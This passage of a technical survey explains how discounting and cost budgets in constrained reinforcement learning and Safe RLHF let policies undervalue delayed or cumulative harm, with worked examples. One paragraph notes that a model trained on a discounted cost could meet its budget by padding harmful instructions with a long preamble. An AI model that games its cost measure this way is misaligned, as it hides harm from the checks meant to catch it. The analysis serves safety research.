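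*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) criticises both Safe RLHF's cost model and its changing multiplier. Five responses to a prompt give five safety labels but ten pairwise comparisons, and the comparisons can outweigh the labels. A safe response that is repeatedly ranked below even safer ones may then get a positive cost, which marks it as unsafe. The cost model also seems to react to keywords. When a novelist asked how a character could pick a lock, it gave a cost of 0.80 to a response that suggested calling a locksmith or waiting. Pandit and colleagues trained a replacement on safety labels alone, and it agreed with human safety judgements about 92 per cent of the time.

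They also replace the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only above the budget:

maximise J_r(π) − λ max(0, J_c(π) − d)

Unlike an ordinary penalty, this one can make the coin toss the pump's only best policy. For any λ above 1.25, exceeding the budget adds more penalty than reward, while staying below it gives up reward without reducing the penalty. The best policy therefore keeps the pump running exactly half the time.

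Pandit and colleagues prove that the best policy exceeds the budget by at most ε if λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest possible reward. A policy that exceeded it by more would incur a penalty greater than any reward it could gain. (If rewards can be as low as −R_max, the possible gain doubles, and λ has to double too.) With rewards between 0 and 10 and a tolerance of 0.1, λ has to be at least 100. In practice they use a moderate λ without calculating R_max, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the models they trained stay within the tolerance. The theorem also concerns average cost, as in Safe RLHF. Human raters preferred the new method's responses to those of existing methods in about 60 per cent of comparisons, for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

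Another weakness of Safe RLHF is that training estimates the average cost from a sample, without a formal guarantee that the true average is within the budget. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) requires the constraint to hold with high confidence. Suppose that 1,000 test responses have an average cost of −0.2 and a standard deviation of 5. The average meets a budget of zero, but its one-sided 95 per cent upper confidence bound is 0.06, so a test at that level would reject the model. Passing such a test wouldn't rule out individual harmful responses.

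*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) also applies the penalty, but without retraining the language model. The method samples several responses to each of a small set of prompts and uses them to find the λ at which the expected cost equals the budget. For each new prompt, the unchanged model writes several complete responses, and the system returns the one with the highest R − λC. A binary search can find λ because the objective also penalizes departures from the original model, which makes the cost fall smoothly as λ rises instead of jumping at one value, as it does for the pump.

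For a three-billion-parameter Llama model, the search gave λ = 0.6. On 1,024 test prompts, choosing responses without a penalty gave very harmful text, while λ = 2 reduced helpfulness for little extra safety. A model trained with Safe RLHF had the best balance of the methods tested. These results were scored with learned reward and cost models. With GPT-4o-mini's scores instead, the value of λ made little difference. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o-mini barely distinguishing helpfulness from harmlessness, since its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned models.

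The calculation is exact only for choosing among whole responses. It is a heuristic when the penalty is used to choose each *token*, the short piece of text that a language model adds at each step. An exact rule for the next token would have to average over every way the response might continue.

### One score per response

Dai and colleagues define cost in general as the discounted sum Σ γ^t c_t, but when they train language models, they assign zero cost to every token except the last, which receives C(y, x), the score for the whole response. For a response of T tokens, the discounted sum would therefore be γ^(T−1) C(y, x). Their constraint omits the discount and uses C(y, x) itself.

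The discounted sum gives no weight to anything that happens after the last token. If a chatbot recommends the wrong dose of a medicine and the user falls ill a week later, the sum has no term for the illness, so raising γ from 0.9 to 0.999999 doesn't give it any weight. The cost model may still penalise the advice if raters recognised similar advice as dangerous, but its score is then a forecast of harm. If the raters didn't know the dose was wrong, the later illness doesn't correct the score. Designers sometimes leave out later consequences on purpose, as in MONA, a training method meant to discourage multi-step plans that overseers can't judge.

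Harm can also build up within a conversation. Safe RLHF handles only single exchanges, which Dai and colleagues list as a limitation. A user could split a dangerous request into five questions whose answers are each innocuous and have negative costs. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats the conversation as a continuing process with an infinite discounted sum of costs, and proves that its two training algorithms converge. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds the requirement that every policy run during training satisfy the constraints, including altered versions used only to collect feedback. Neither method counts harm that occurs after the conversation ends.

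### A safety budget for every token

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, do use a discounted cost with many terms. Their method, InferenceGuard, leaves the language model unchanged and steers it as it writes. Each token can have its own safety cost c_t, so the system can detect a harmful response before it is complete. The state includes the prompt, the text so far and the remaining budget z, which starts at d and changes with every token:

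z_{t+1} = (z_t − c_t) / γ

With a budget of 10 and γ = 0.99, a first token with a cost of 2 leaves (10 − 2)/0.99 ≈ 8.08 for the remaining tokens. The pump controller's running allowance is updated in the same way, but the calculation is simpler here. Adding a given token always produces the same next text, so the system doesn't have to divide the budget among several possible next states.

InferenceGuard turns the budget into an ordinary cost-minimisation problem. While z is positive, the task cost has its usual value, which is low for a helpful response. Once z reaches zero or below, the task cost becomes infinite. Safety costs can't be negative, so a response that has exceeded the budget can't get back within it. Ji and colleagues prove that if the best policy for this problem has a finite expected cost, it stays within the budget *almost surely*, meaning with probability one, because any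 chance of exceeding the budget, however small, would make the expected cost infinite.

The theorem requires that safety costs be non-negative and that some policy be able to finish within the budget. The costs and transitions must also meet mathematical conditions, including forms of continuity. Because the method works with the language model's internal state instead of its text, that state must contain enough information to reproduce the costs and transitions exactly. Safe RLHF's cost model violates the non-negativity condition unless someone adjusts its scores, for instance by replacing negative ones with zero.

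The working system only approximates the policy in the theorem. The language model writes several candidate continuations, and the search keeps the best ones and extends them until the responses are complete. When costs are available only for finished text, a small critic network predicts whether the finished response will stay within the budget and how good it will be. Candidates predicted to exceed the budget receive a large finite penalty. If no candidate is safe, the search tries again, excluding each failed token from the position where it failed. The search can still fail if the critic is wrong or no sampled continuation is safe.

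Ji and colleagues tested InferenceGuard on PKU-SafeRLHF, which has 3,400 test examples, using a cost budget of 10. With InferenceGuard, 91.04 per cent of Alpaca-7B's responses stayed within the budget, as did 100 per cent of those from Beaver-v3, a model that Safe RLHF had already made safer. The ideal policy would never exceed the budget, but nearly 9 per cent of Alpaca-7B's responses did. A cost model from Safe RLHF scored the responses, so the 100 per cent figure doesn't mean that people found every response harmless. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, for future work.

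Even a perfect search would limit only the discounted cost. At γ = 0.99, a cost of 100 at token 400 uses 1.8 of the budget of 10.

### Why γ is normally 1

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all frameworks for training language models set γ = 1. Responses have a maximum length, so the total reward is finite without discounting. In many set-ups the only reward comes at the end, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With γ = 1, every token leading to a correct answer gets the same credit, however long the response. A lower γ makes the final reward worth less in a longer response.

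The choice of discount factor γ also depends on what counts as an action. Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025) note in *GEM* that if each token is an action, an episode can last thousands of steps, and successful training has tended to use one final reward with γ = 1. Other researchers treat a whole multi-turn interaction as one action, which leaves no later steps to discount, so γ is effectively 1.

Li, Tsu and colleagues (2026), in *Fibration Policy Optimization*, argue that later tokens must not be discounted at all, because often only the finished response shows whether the answer is correct. This concern is justified when γ is low, because training would then favour guessing. At γ = 0.99, a correct answer of 1,000 tokens is worth about 0.00004, while a 100-token guess that is right once in a thousand attempts is worth 0.00037 on average, over eight times as much. Raising γ towards 1 during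 training is a possible compromise, but Li and colleagues consider it impractical because sparse, all-or-nothing rewards make the discounted estimates unstable.

Setting γ to 1 also has a theoretical drawback. Trust region policy optimization, which CPO extends to constrained problems, guarantees improvement only if each update stays within a radius of (1 − γ)/(8γ). This radius is 0.0013 at γ = 0.99 and zero at γ = 1, where Li and colleagues prove that it allows no change to the policy. They propose still limiting the size of updates, but setting the limit by tuning.

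### Discounting as pressure towards shorter responses

The preference for short responses can be useful when a model writes out long reasoning before its answer, since every extra token takes time and computing power. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, train with the reward

γ^K r_correct + r_format

where K is the number of reasoning tokens, r_correct is the reward for a right answer and r_format is the reward for laying out the response properly. Only the first reward shrinks as the reasoning gets longer.

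For any finite set of policies, a discount factor γ close enough to 1 provably favours the most accurate policies and, among those, the ones whose successful responses are shortest on average. How close γ must be depends on the available policies. Suppose one policy uses 500 tokens and is right 80 per cent of the time, while another uses 200 tokens and is right 70 per cent of the time. The more accurate policy scores higher only if 0.8γ^500 exceeds 0.7γ^200, which requires γ to be above about 0.99955.

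Ayoub and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems with and without discounting. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to each question and scores each answer relative to the others. Some of the results were:

| Model | Test | Accuracy, γ = 1 (%) | Accuracy, discounted (%) | Mean tokens, γ = 1 | Mean tokens, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
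| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.06 | 91.07 | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.87 | 81.07 | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.80 | 64.55 | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.48 | 24.75 | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.00 | 19.33 | 1,264 | 800 |
| Phi-4 | MINERVA | 28.46 | 29.85 | 554 | 318 |
| Phi-4 | OLYMPIAD | 36.91 | 35.67 | 1,060 | 708 |

Responses became 13 to 22 per cent shorter on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, and on the harder MATH set, with almost no change in accuracy. Phi-4's responses became 33 to 43 per cent shorter. Phi-4 also gained five points on AIME 2025, but this is weak evidence that shorter reasoning is more accurate, because the gain amounts to fewer than two of the competition's 30 problems.

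The table shows results for a carefully chosen γ. For each model and dataset, Ayoub and colleagues picked the discounted setting with the shortest responses among those that matched the undiscounted model's accuracy in training. When they varied γ for a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, lower values consistently shortened its responses but could also reduce accuracy. Discounting every token instead of just the reasoning lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 0.5 to 1 percentage point, partly because models left out formatting tags or dropped zeros from long numbers. The training also penalises departures from a recent copy of the model, because a model that changes too quickly can learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason.

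These results are evidence against a rule that γ must be 1, at least for reasoning of several hundred tokens. GRPO may also weaken the objection that discounting suppresses the final signal. It usually divides reward differences by their spread within a group of answers to the same question, so the discount cancels out if the answers are equally long and equally well formatted. If the formatting differs, though, a heavily discounted correctness reward can become negligible beside the formatting reward. For very long reasoning, even a γ close to 1 may be too low. At γ = 0.9995, the reward for a correct answer after 10,000 reasoning tokens falls to less than 1 per cent of its original value.

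Discounting can also apply per turn instead of per token. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small language model, to guess a number from 1 to 50. After each guess, the environment indicated whether the target was higher or lower. With lower values of γ, the model used fewer turns and approached the optimum, which they give as log₂(50), or about 5.6. That figure is approximate, since binary search, which halves the remaining range with each guess, needs 4.86 guesses on average and six at most.

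In a number-guessing game with unlimited turns, where the only reward is 1 for the right guess, training with γ = 1 doesn't favor binary search over counting up from 1. At γ = 0.9 per turn, binary search has an expected return of 0.67, compared with 0.20 for counting. Liu and colleagues point out that researchers who use GRPO on whole interactions can't create this incentive through γ, and have instead tuned the maximum number of turns.

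For harm, discounting can instead favor longer responses, because a positive cost at the last token is discounted more the later it comes. At γ = 0.999, a final cost of 5 counts as 4.5 after 100 tokens but only 1.8 after 1,000. A model trained on the discounted sum could meet its budget by adding a long preamble to harmful instructions. Safe RLHF's constraint avoids this incentive because it uses the undiscounted score.

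## How discounting makes late harm cheap

A long preamble lowers the discounted cost of a harmful answer without making the answer any less harmful. Delay does the same for every other kind of harm. Suppose a policy can take a gain g now at the price of a harm H at step T, and nothing else changes. The trade adds g − γ^T H to the discounted total, so an optimal policy accepts it whenever

g > γ^T H, or equivalently T > ln(H/g) / ln(1/γ)

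The optimal policy accepts a harm of 1,000 in exchange for an immediate gain of 1 once the harm is about 688 steps away if γ = 0.99, or about 6,905 steps away if γ = 0.999. Suppose the pump controller could save one litre of solvent this week by skipping a repair, but doing so would lead to a 1,000-litre spill 688 weeks (about 13 years) later. At γ = 0.99, the optimal policy would skip the repair.

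Making H larger adds little protection, because the threshold grows only with the logarithm of H. At γ = 0.99, each doubling of the harm moves the threshold 69 steps later. A harm of a million becomes acceptable at step 1,375, which is less than two and a half minutes ahead for a driving system that acts ten times a second.

Discounting shrinks the weight of late harm even when harm is carefully defined. In *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wu and Shi (2026) define a treatment as harmful to a patient if the outcome is worse than it would have been under a reference treatment. They subtract β times the share of patients harmed from each step's outcome, then discount the result. Harming a share h of patients at step t therefore lowers the objective by βγ^t h. With monthly visits and γ = 0.99, harming 10% of patients ten years from now counts about as much as harming 3% today.

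### Permanent harm within a budget

A cost budget has the same weakness. Consider a policy that does no harm for 500 steps, then one unit of harm at every step forever. Its discounted cost is γ^500/(1 − γ), which is about 0.66 at γ = 0.99, so it stays within a budget of 1. Its undiscounted total is infinite, and its long-run average, which a limit on average cost would apply to, is one unit per step. At γ = 0.999 the discounted cost is about 606, so the policy exceeds the same budget.

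*Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) shows how a small enough limit on discounted cost bounds the probability of harm within a fixed window. Each step in an unsafe state counts as one unit before discounting. If the expected discounted total is at most δγ^T, the probability of entering an unsafe state at any time up to step T is at most δ. This holds because every step in the window has a weight of at least γ^T, so the expected number of unsafe steps in the window is at most δ, and the probability of at least one such step can't be greater than the expected number.

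For a one per cent risk over 1,000 steps at γ = 0.99, this budget is 0.00000043. To show that some policy can meet it, the theorem assumes that there is a policy whose chance of ever becoming unsafe is about four in a billion. The budget still permits a policy that becomes permanently unsafe 917 steps after the 1,000-step window ends. *Towards Safe Continuing Task Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Chamon and Paternain, 2021) extends the approach to systems that cannot be restarted between trials, but its guarantee also stops at step T.

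### The penalty theorem

A designer can try to cancel the discount by making the penalty for failure large enough, but whether this works depends on how long failure takes to occur. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) gives the example of a car approaching a pedestrian too fast to stop. The car hasn't hit anyone yet, but braking can no longer prevent the collision, so the paper calls its state irrecoverable. Irrecoverable states lie outside what Massiani and colleagues call the *viability kernel*, the set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever. Once a system leaves this set, it will eventually fail under any policy.

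The theorem assumes that this time has an upper limit. Let T be the largest possible number of steps between the action that makes failure unavoidable and the failure itself, and suppose that each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. A policy that leaves the kernel can earn at most 1/(1 − γ) before it fails. It must then pay the penalty p, with a weight of at least γ^T. A policy that stays in the kernel earns at least zero. Leaving is therefore never worthwhile if pγ^T > 1/(1 − γ), that is, if

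p > γ^(−T) / (1 − γ)

Massiani and colleagues derive a more exact threshold that grows with T in the same way. At γ = 0.99, the factor γ^(−T) is about 150 for a delay of 500 steps and 23,000 for 1,000 steps. If the reward never exceeds 1 per step, the sufficient penalty is about 15,000 for the shorter delay and 2.3 million for the longer one.

Under these assumptions, there is always a finite penalty that is large enough, and the designer doesn't need to find an exact value. In theory, a larger penalty does no damage, because policies that never fail never incur it, so raising it doesn't change how they rank against each other.

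Massiani and colleagues find the same exponential growth in an exact threshold, so it doesn't come only from a loose proof. In their example, a robot on a shelf loses 1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end, at most five units away, and gains 1 per unit of time while falling off. Time is continuous and the weight on time t is e^(−t/τ), so τ acts as the effective horizon. With τ = 1, the smallest penalty that keeps the robot on the shelf is 4.4 if the fall lasts one unit of time, 295 if it lasts five and about 43,900 if it lasts ten.

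The size of the penalty needed also depends on the reward function. In the simulated satellite task, with γ = 0.6, any penalty above zero was enough when the only reward was for holding the target position at rest. When the satellite earned reward for being near the target at any speed, it could collect some of that reward on its way to a crash, so the penalty had to be 111.

One remedy is to penalise the robot when it crosses the edge of the shelf instead of when it hits the floor. T counts the steps until the penalty, so this removes the exponential factor. Massiani and colleagues therefore recommend penalising the earlier of two causally linked doomed states. But the designer has to recognise that state, and usually only the failure is easy to define. For slow failures, finding the point after which failure is unavoidable may be most of the difficulty.

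Without discounting, the required penalty grows far more slowly. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) study tasks that always end, either safely or in failure. Their sufficient penalty is the range of possible rewards times D/C, where D is the longest expected duration of the task and C measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of a safe ending. In a deterministic task, C is 1, so if rewards span one unit, a penalty of about 1,000 is enough for a task of 1,000 steps. With discounting at γ = 0.99, a failure delayed by 1,000 steps requires a penalty of 2.3 million. Randomness lowers C, which raises the undiscounted penalty.

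### Learning from very large penalties

The penalty has the same nominal size whenever failure occurs, so a penalty just large enough to deter a distant failure is far larger than needed to deter an immediate one. With p = 2.3 million and γ = 0.99, an action with a 1-in-23,000 chance of immediate failure has an expected penalty of 100, as much as the system could earn over its entire future. The theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming deterministic dynamics, where an action either leads to unavoidable failure or doesn't. When no policy can rule out failure, Massiani and colleagues expect penalties to make the resulting policies worse at the task.

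The values are also hard to approximate with a neural network, which would have to predict numbers from +100 to −2.3 million. An error of only 0.01 per cent of that range is 230 units, more than all the available reward. Massiani and colleagues warn of poor exploration and ill-conditioned optimisation. They leave open whether any finite penalty guarantees safety once a network approximates the values.

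Even much smaller penalties can slow learning. In a small grid world where reaching the goal earned 1, Nangue Tasse and colleagues varied the penalty for stepping into lava from 0 to 5. Small penalties produced unsafe policies, and large ones slowed learning. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) found signs that penalties for failure initially discouraged a system from moving forward in a simulated locomotion task. Raising their weight gradually from 0.01 to 1 gave faster early progress than using the full weight from the start.

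In the limiting case, the penalty is so large that the task reward no longer matters. *RLVP* (2026) tested this by removing the task reward, and task success fell to zero in every repetition. The policy learned to avoid penalties by doing nothing useful, which the paper calls the inaction trap.

Penalties can still work for failures that happen quickly. Thomas and colleagues used γ = 0.99 and looked ahead ten steps, so γ^(−T) was only about 1.1, in simulated tasks where a robot could fall over or hit its head. Their method set the penalty from the formula and had fewer safety violations than several other methods, with competitive task rewards. Preventing a failure that takes 1,000 steps to appear would also require accurate predictions over a much longer period, and prediction errors compound from step to step.

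### Preferences that reverse twice

Raising γ reduces the required penalty and gives late harm more weight, but it isn't always a safe correction. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) describes a fork where the left branch pays 10 immediately. The right branch pays nothing at first, then 50, then −50, so its discounted value is 50γ − 50γ². The right branch has the higher discounted value when γ(1 − γ) > 0.2, which is true for γ between about 0.276 and 0.724.

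| γ | Left branch | Right branch | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 4.5 | Left |
| 0.5 | 10 | 12.5 | Right |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.5 | Left |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | Left |

At γ = 0.1 the optimal policy avoids the harmful branch only because the gain of 50 is too far away to count for much. If a designer raised γ to 0.5 to make the system more careful about the future, the policy would take the harmful branch instead, because the gain starts to matter at a lower γ than the loss does.

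Such low discount factors are unusual, but with longer delays the reversals occur at values that designers do use. If the 50 arrives at step 100 and the −50 at step 200, the right branch is better for γ between about 0.987 and 0.997. An optimal policy then goes left at 0.98, right at 0.99 and left again at 0.999. So even if the optimal choice is the same at two values of γ, it can be different at values between them.

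The number of possible reversals depends on the order of gains and losses. Subtracting one branch's rewards from the other's gives a polynomial in γ, and by Descartes' rule of signs it has at most as many positive roots as its coefficients have sign changes. In the fork, the right branch is behind by 10, then ahead by 50, then behind by 50. This pattern of early benefit followed by late harm has two sign changes, so it can produce two reversals. Samiei and colleagues also describe a fork with 10 on the left and a jackpot of 200 four steps later on the right, which has one sign change and one reversal, at γ of about 0.47.

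The effect is milder for the robot on the shelf. If a fall lasts one unit of time, lengthening the horizon τ from 0.1 to 1.5 cuts the required penalty from about 4,400 to 4.2. Lengthening the horizon further raises the penalty back towards 6, because the cost of travelling to the safe end of the shelf then counts almost in full.

### Postponing an unavoidable cost

Even when a policy can't avoid a harm, discounting rewards it for delaying the harm. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves the corresponding result for success. If arriving safely after N steps is worth β^N, where β is the discount factor, then among policies that arrive, maximising the value means arriving as early as possible. For a harm with cost H and discount factor γ, the discounted cost γ^N H is smallest when N is as large as possible, so minimising it means delaying the harm as long as possible.

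Delaying a harm sometimes helps. A car that brakes before an unavoidable collision gives the pedestrian time to move, and a model of the situation could include that benefit explicitly. Discounting rewards delay even when it has no such benefit. At γ = 0.99, postponing a harm of 1,000 by one step reduces its discounted value by 1 per cent, or 10 units. An optimal policy would therefore accept a harm of 9 at every step, forever, to avoid a single harm of 1,000 now, because the endless series has a discounted total of only 900. The undiscounted total exceeds 1,000 after 112 steps.

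The incentive to delay remains even if the problem gets worse in the meantime. Suppose a leak that someone must eventually clean up grows by 1 per cent per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, each step of delay multiplies the discounted cost of the clean-up by 1.01 × 0.99 = 0.9999, so waiting always lowers it slightly. If the deadline is step 1,000, the optimal policy waits until then, when the clean-up is about 21,000 times as large. Without a deadline, the same incentive can keep a controller from ever finishing a task with an upfront cost.

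In the penalty theorem, T is the longest time to failure under any policy, so a system that can delay a crash for longer needs a larger penalty to deter it from making the crash unavoidable.

### Discounting as uncertainty

The best defence of these results is that the process may end before the harm occurs. If γ is the chance that the process continues at each step, a harm of 1,000 at step 688 counts for about 1 because the process has only about one chance in a thousand of lasting that long. If a factory really has a 1 per cent chance of closing each week, and closing would prevent the spill, then the controller's choice to skip the repair is reasonable.

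*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) derives the discount for rewards that a system must survive to collect. Harm to other people can happen even if the system doesn't survive. If the factory closes but the solvent tank stays in the ground, the spill still happens, so the probability of closure is no reason to give the spill less weight. The relevant hazard is the chance that something prevents the harm, which may be far smaller than the chance that the controller stops running.

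The hazard must also be known. With the uncertain hazard described earlier, which averages one in a hundred per step and gives step t a weight of 1/(1 + t/100), the gain of 1 outweighs the harm of 1,000 only if the harm comes after step 99,900. The permanent harm that begins at step 500 has an infinite total under this weighting, so it exceeds every budget. Late steps keep this much weight because a process that has lasted that long probably has a low hazard and will probably continue. If the hazard changes over time in a known way, *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* uses the probability that the process is still running as the weight.

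Fedus and colleagues compared single discount factors with weights matched to the true distribution of hazards. Their test was a simple choice among paths, where longer paths had larger rewards and each run had a random hazard rate. The matched weights gave a mean squared error of 0.002 in the estimated value of a path, compared with at least 0.566 for the single factors they tried. When the hazards came from a uniform distribution instead, the errors were closer, at 0.235 against 0.266. A single factor tuned to 0.975 still led to the best path in the original test, so wrong weights don't always lead to a wrong decision.

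The defence fails more seriously when the policy itself changes the hazard. Suppose careful operation earns a reward of 1 per step with a 0.1 per cent chance of ending the process at each step, and reckless operation earns 1.5 with a 1 per cent chance. A designer who applies γ = 0.99 to both gets totals of 100 and 150 and prefers reckless operation. The true expected totals are 1,000 and 150. A fixed γ assumes the same hazard under every policy, so the objective does not reward the careful policy for reducing it.

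*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) makes the discount depend on behaviour. It replaces γ with γα(s, a), where α(s, a) is a continuation probability for each state and action that the designer calculates from violations of limits such as joint torque. Violations then reduce the value of everything that follows.

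If an objective contains only costs, this change would make matters worse, for the same reason that wrecking the pump can have a lower total cost than servicing it. A policy that does half a unit of harm per step and has a 1 per cent chance of ending the process each time has an expected total cost of 50. Raising that chance to 10 per cent cuts the total to 5. Milosevic and colleagues show that if f is a cost between 0 and 1 and the reward is 1 − f, the constant 1 adds a term proportional to the probability of survival. In the example, the totals are still 50 and 5, but they are now rewards, so the safer policy scores higher.

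The method can also require a minimum probability of survival, but this probability is averaged over a random horizon whose distribution still depends on γ. At γ = 0.99, a policy that always fails at step 230, and never earlier, satisfies a 90 per cent survival requirement.

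## Discounted plans that miss the goal or lose stability

Georgiev and colleagues show that a discounted policy may never finish its task, even when the goal is only a few steps away. In their example, a robot moves along a line of six positions, numbered 0 to 5. It starts at position 0, has to reach position 5, and moves one position left or right at each step. A step from position x costs x + 1, so the trip costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15, and costs stop once the robot arrives. If the robot tries to move left from position 0, it stays there and incurs a cost of 1.

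Without discounting, staying at the start forever has an infinite cost, so the robot should go. With discounting, staying costs 1/(1 − γ) and the trip costs 1 + 2γ + 3γ² + 4γ³ + 5γ⁴. Staying costs less when γ is below about 0.916. At γ = 0.9, for example, staying costs 10 and the trip costs 11.43, so the optimal policy never leaves. After 16 steps, the robot's undiscounted cost is 16, compared with 15 for the trip.

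The robot stays where it is because discounting caps the cost of staying at 10, however long it stays. Distance to the goal isn't the cause, since the effective horizon at γ = 0.9 is ten steps, twice the length of the trip. A robot that starts at position 1 turns back, but one that starts at position 2 finishes, because from there the rest of the trip costs 10.65 and turning back costs 12.9.

Georgiev and colleagues prove that the same failure can occur in any planning problem where the robot can reach the goal but can also follow a cycle that avoids it. For some positive step costs and some discount factor, the optimal discounted policy never reaches the goal, so its true cost is infinite. The proof uses the fact that repeating the cycle forever has a finite discounted cost, c/(1 − γ^N), where N is the number of steps in one lap and c is the discounted cost of that lap. Some step costs therefore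 make it smaller than the discounted cost of reaching the goal.

If the step costs are already fixed, a γ close enough to 1 prevents the failure. Let L be the true cost of the trip and c_min the smallest cost of any step before the goal. Never arriving costs at least c_min/(1 − γ), so the robot will make the trip if γ is above 1 − c_min/L. This threshold is 14/15, or about 0.933, for the six positions, and 0.9999 for a trip that costs 10,000 times as much as the cheapest step. A designer who doesn't know L can only guess γ, and Georgiev and colleagues consider a γ chosen this way a heuristic. They compare it to potential functions in motion planning, which steer a robot "downhill" towards its goal but can trap it in a dip along the way.

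### Endless delay under a reachability requirement

A designer could instead make arrival compulsory and minimise discounted cost only among the policies that reach the goal. Savas, Verginis and colleagues (2021), in *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints*, show that this problem may have no optimal policy. In their example, an agent can wait at no cost or pay 1 to move to the target. Suppose it moves with probability δ at each step. It will then arrive eventually with probability one for any δ above zero, and its expected discounted cost is

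δ / (1 − γ(1 − δ))

At γ = 0.9, moving at once has a discounted cost of 1. If the agent instead moves with probability δ at each step, the expected cost is 0.53 for δ = 0.1, 0.09 for δ = 0.01 and 0.01 for δ = 0.001. Reducing δ always lowers the cost, but at δ = 0 the agent never arrives, which violates the requirement. Waiting a little longer therefore improves on any permissible policy.

Adding a cost of 0.1 for each step of waiting doesn't necessarily help. Waiting forever then costs 0.1/(1 − γ), which is less than 1 for any γ below 0.9, and there is again no best policy. An ordinary discounted cost budget doesn't have this problem, because it gives almost no weight to what happens very late. The probability of *ever* arriving isn't discounted, so it is one for every positive δ and drops to zero at δ = 0.

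Savas and colleagues prove that policies with costs arbitrarily close to the lowest possible always exist, and they show how to construct one. Their method removes every action that lowers the chance of reaching the target, finds the policy with the lowest discounted cost using the remaining actions, and then gives each unused action a tiny probability. In the example, a policy within 0.01 of the lowest cost waits about 990 steps on average. Policies closer to the lowest cost wait even longer, which is probably the opposite of what the designer wanted.

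If policies cannot randomise and must choose based only on the current state, an optimum exists again, because there are only finitely many such policies. In this example, the optimal policy is to move at once. In larger problems the optimum can be hard to find, because deciding whether such a policy can meet a given cost limit is NP-complete.

### The linear-quadratic regulator

Many systems have no goal at which they can stop. A drone must stay level and a reactor must stay near its set temperature, so the controller has to keep correcting deviations. The linear-quadratic regulator, or LQR, is the standard mathematical version of this task. The state x is the deviation from the target, and the action u is the correction. The next deviation is a linear function of both, and the cost of a step is quadratic, so doubling both quadruples the cost. The best policy is always a proportional correction,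 u = −Kx, where K is a number called the gain.

Zanon, Gros and Palladino (2021), in *Stability-Constrained Markov Decision Processes Using MPC*, work through the system

x′ = 2x + u, with a cost of x² + u² per step

Left alone, the deviation doubles at every step. With the correction u = −Kx, it is multiplied by 2 − K instead. The controller stabilises the system, meaning that the deviation shrinks to zero, if K is between 1 and 3. Starting from a deviation of 1, the discounted cost is

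(1 + K²) / (1 − γ(2 − K)²)

as long as γ(2 − K)² is below 1. With γ below 1, this condition is weaker than stability. The deviation can grow by any factor less than 1/√γ per step and the total will still be finite. Minimising the formula over K gives:

| γ | Best gain K | Growth factor per step | Deviation after 20 steps | Discounted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 1.73 | about 61,000 | 1.53 |
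| 0.2 | 0.62 | 1.38 | about 650 | 2.24 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1.28 | 0.72 | 0.0014 | 3.56 |
| 1 | 1.62 | 0.38 | 0.000000004 | 4.24 |

The discounted optimum stabilises the system only if γ is above 1/3. At γ = 0.2 the deviation grows by 38 per cent per step, and the cost at step 20 is about 580,000. That step's discount weight is about 10⁻¹⁴, so it adds almost nothing to the total discounted cost of 2.24.

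*Stabilizing Dynamical Systems via Policy Gradient Methods* (Perdomo, Umenberger and Simchowitz, 2021) uses a well-known equivalence that explains the result. Solving the discounted problem is the same as solving an undiscounted one in which the next state is multiplied by √γ. At γ = 0.2, the optimiser is therefore solving for the system x′ = 0.89x + 0.45u, where deviations die out without any correction. The optimal gain for that system is too weak for the real one.

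A stabilising gain would have raised the discounted cost only slightly here. At γ = 0.2, a gain of 1 holds the deviation constant at a discounted cost of 2.5, and a gain of 1.1 shrinks it by 10 per cent per step at a cost of 2.64. No stabilising gain minimises the cost, for the same reason that no delay does in the example above. The cost keeps falling as K decreases towards 1, but at 1 the deviation no longer shrinks. Zanon and colleagues point out that designers normally avoid this problem by requiring a small margin.

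Changing the cost weights can also make the discounted optimum stable when the system is known. At γ = 0.2, any weight above 3 on x² is enough. But Perdomo and colleagues prove that no weights chosen in advance work for every system. They fix how a two-variable system behaves without corrections, with one deviation doubling each step. They then show that, for any cost weights and any γ below 1/4, the corrections can affect the system in a way that lets some policy stabilise it, but the discounted optimum does not.

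### Tests for stability

With known dynamics, an engineer can check stability directly by calculating how the controlled system evolves. If the controller comes from learned estimates of future cost, a test based on those estimates is more useful. Let V(x) be the optimal discounted cost from state x. The Bellman equation gives

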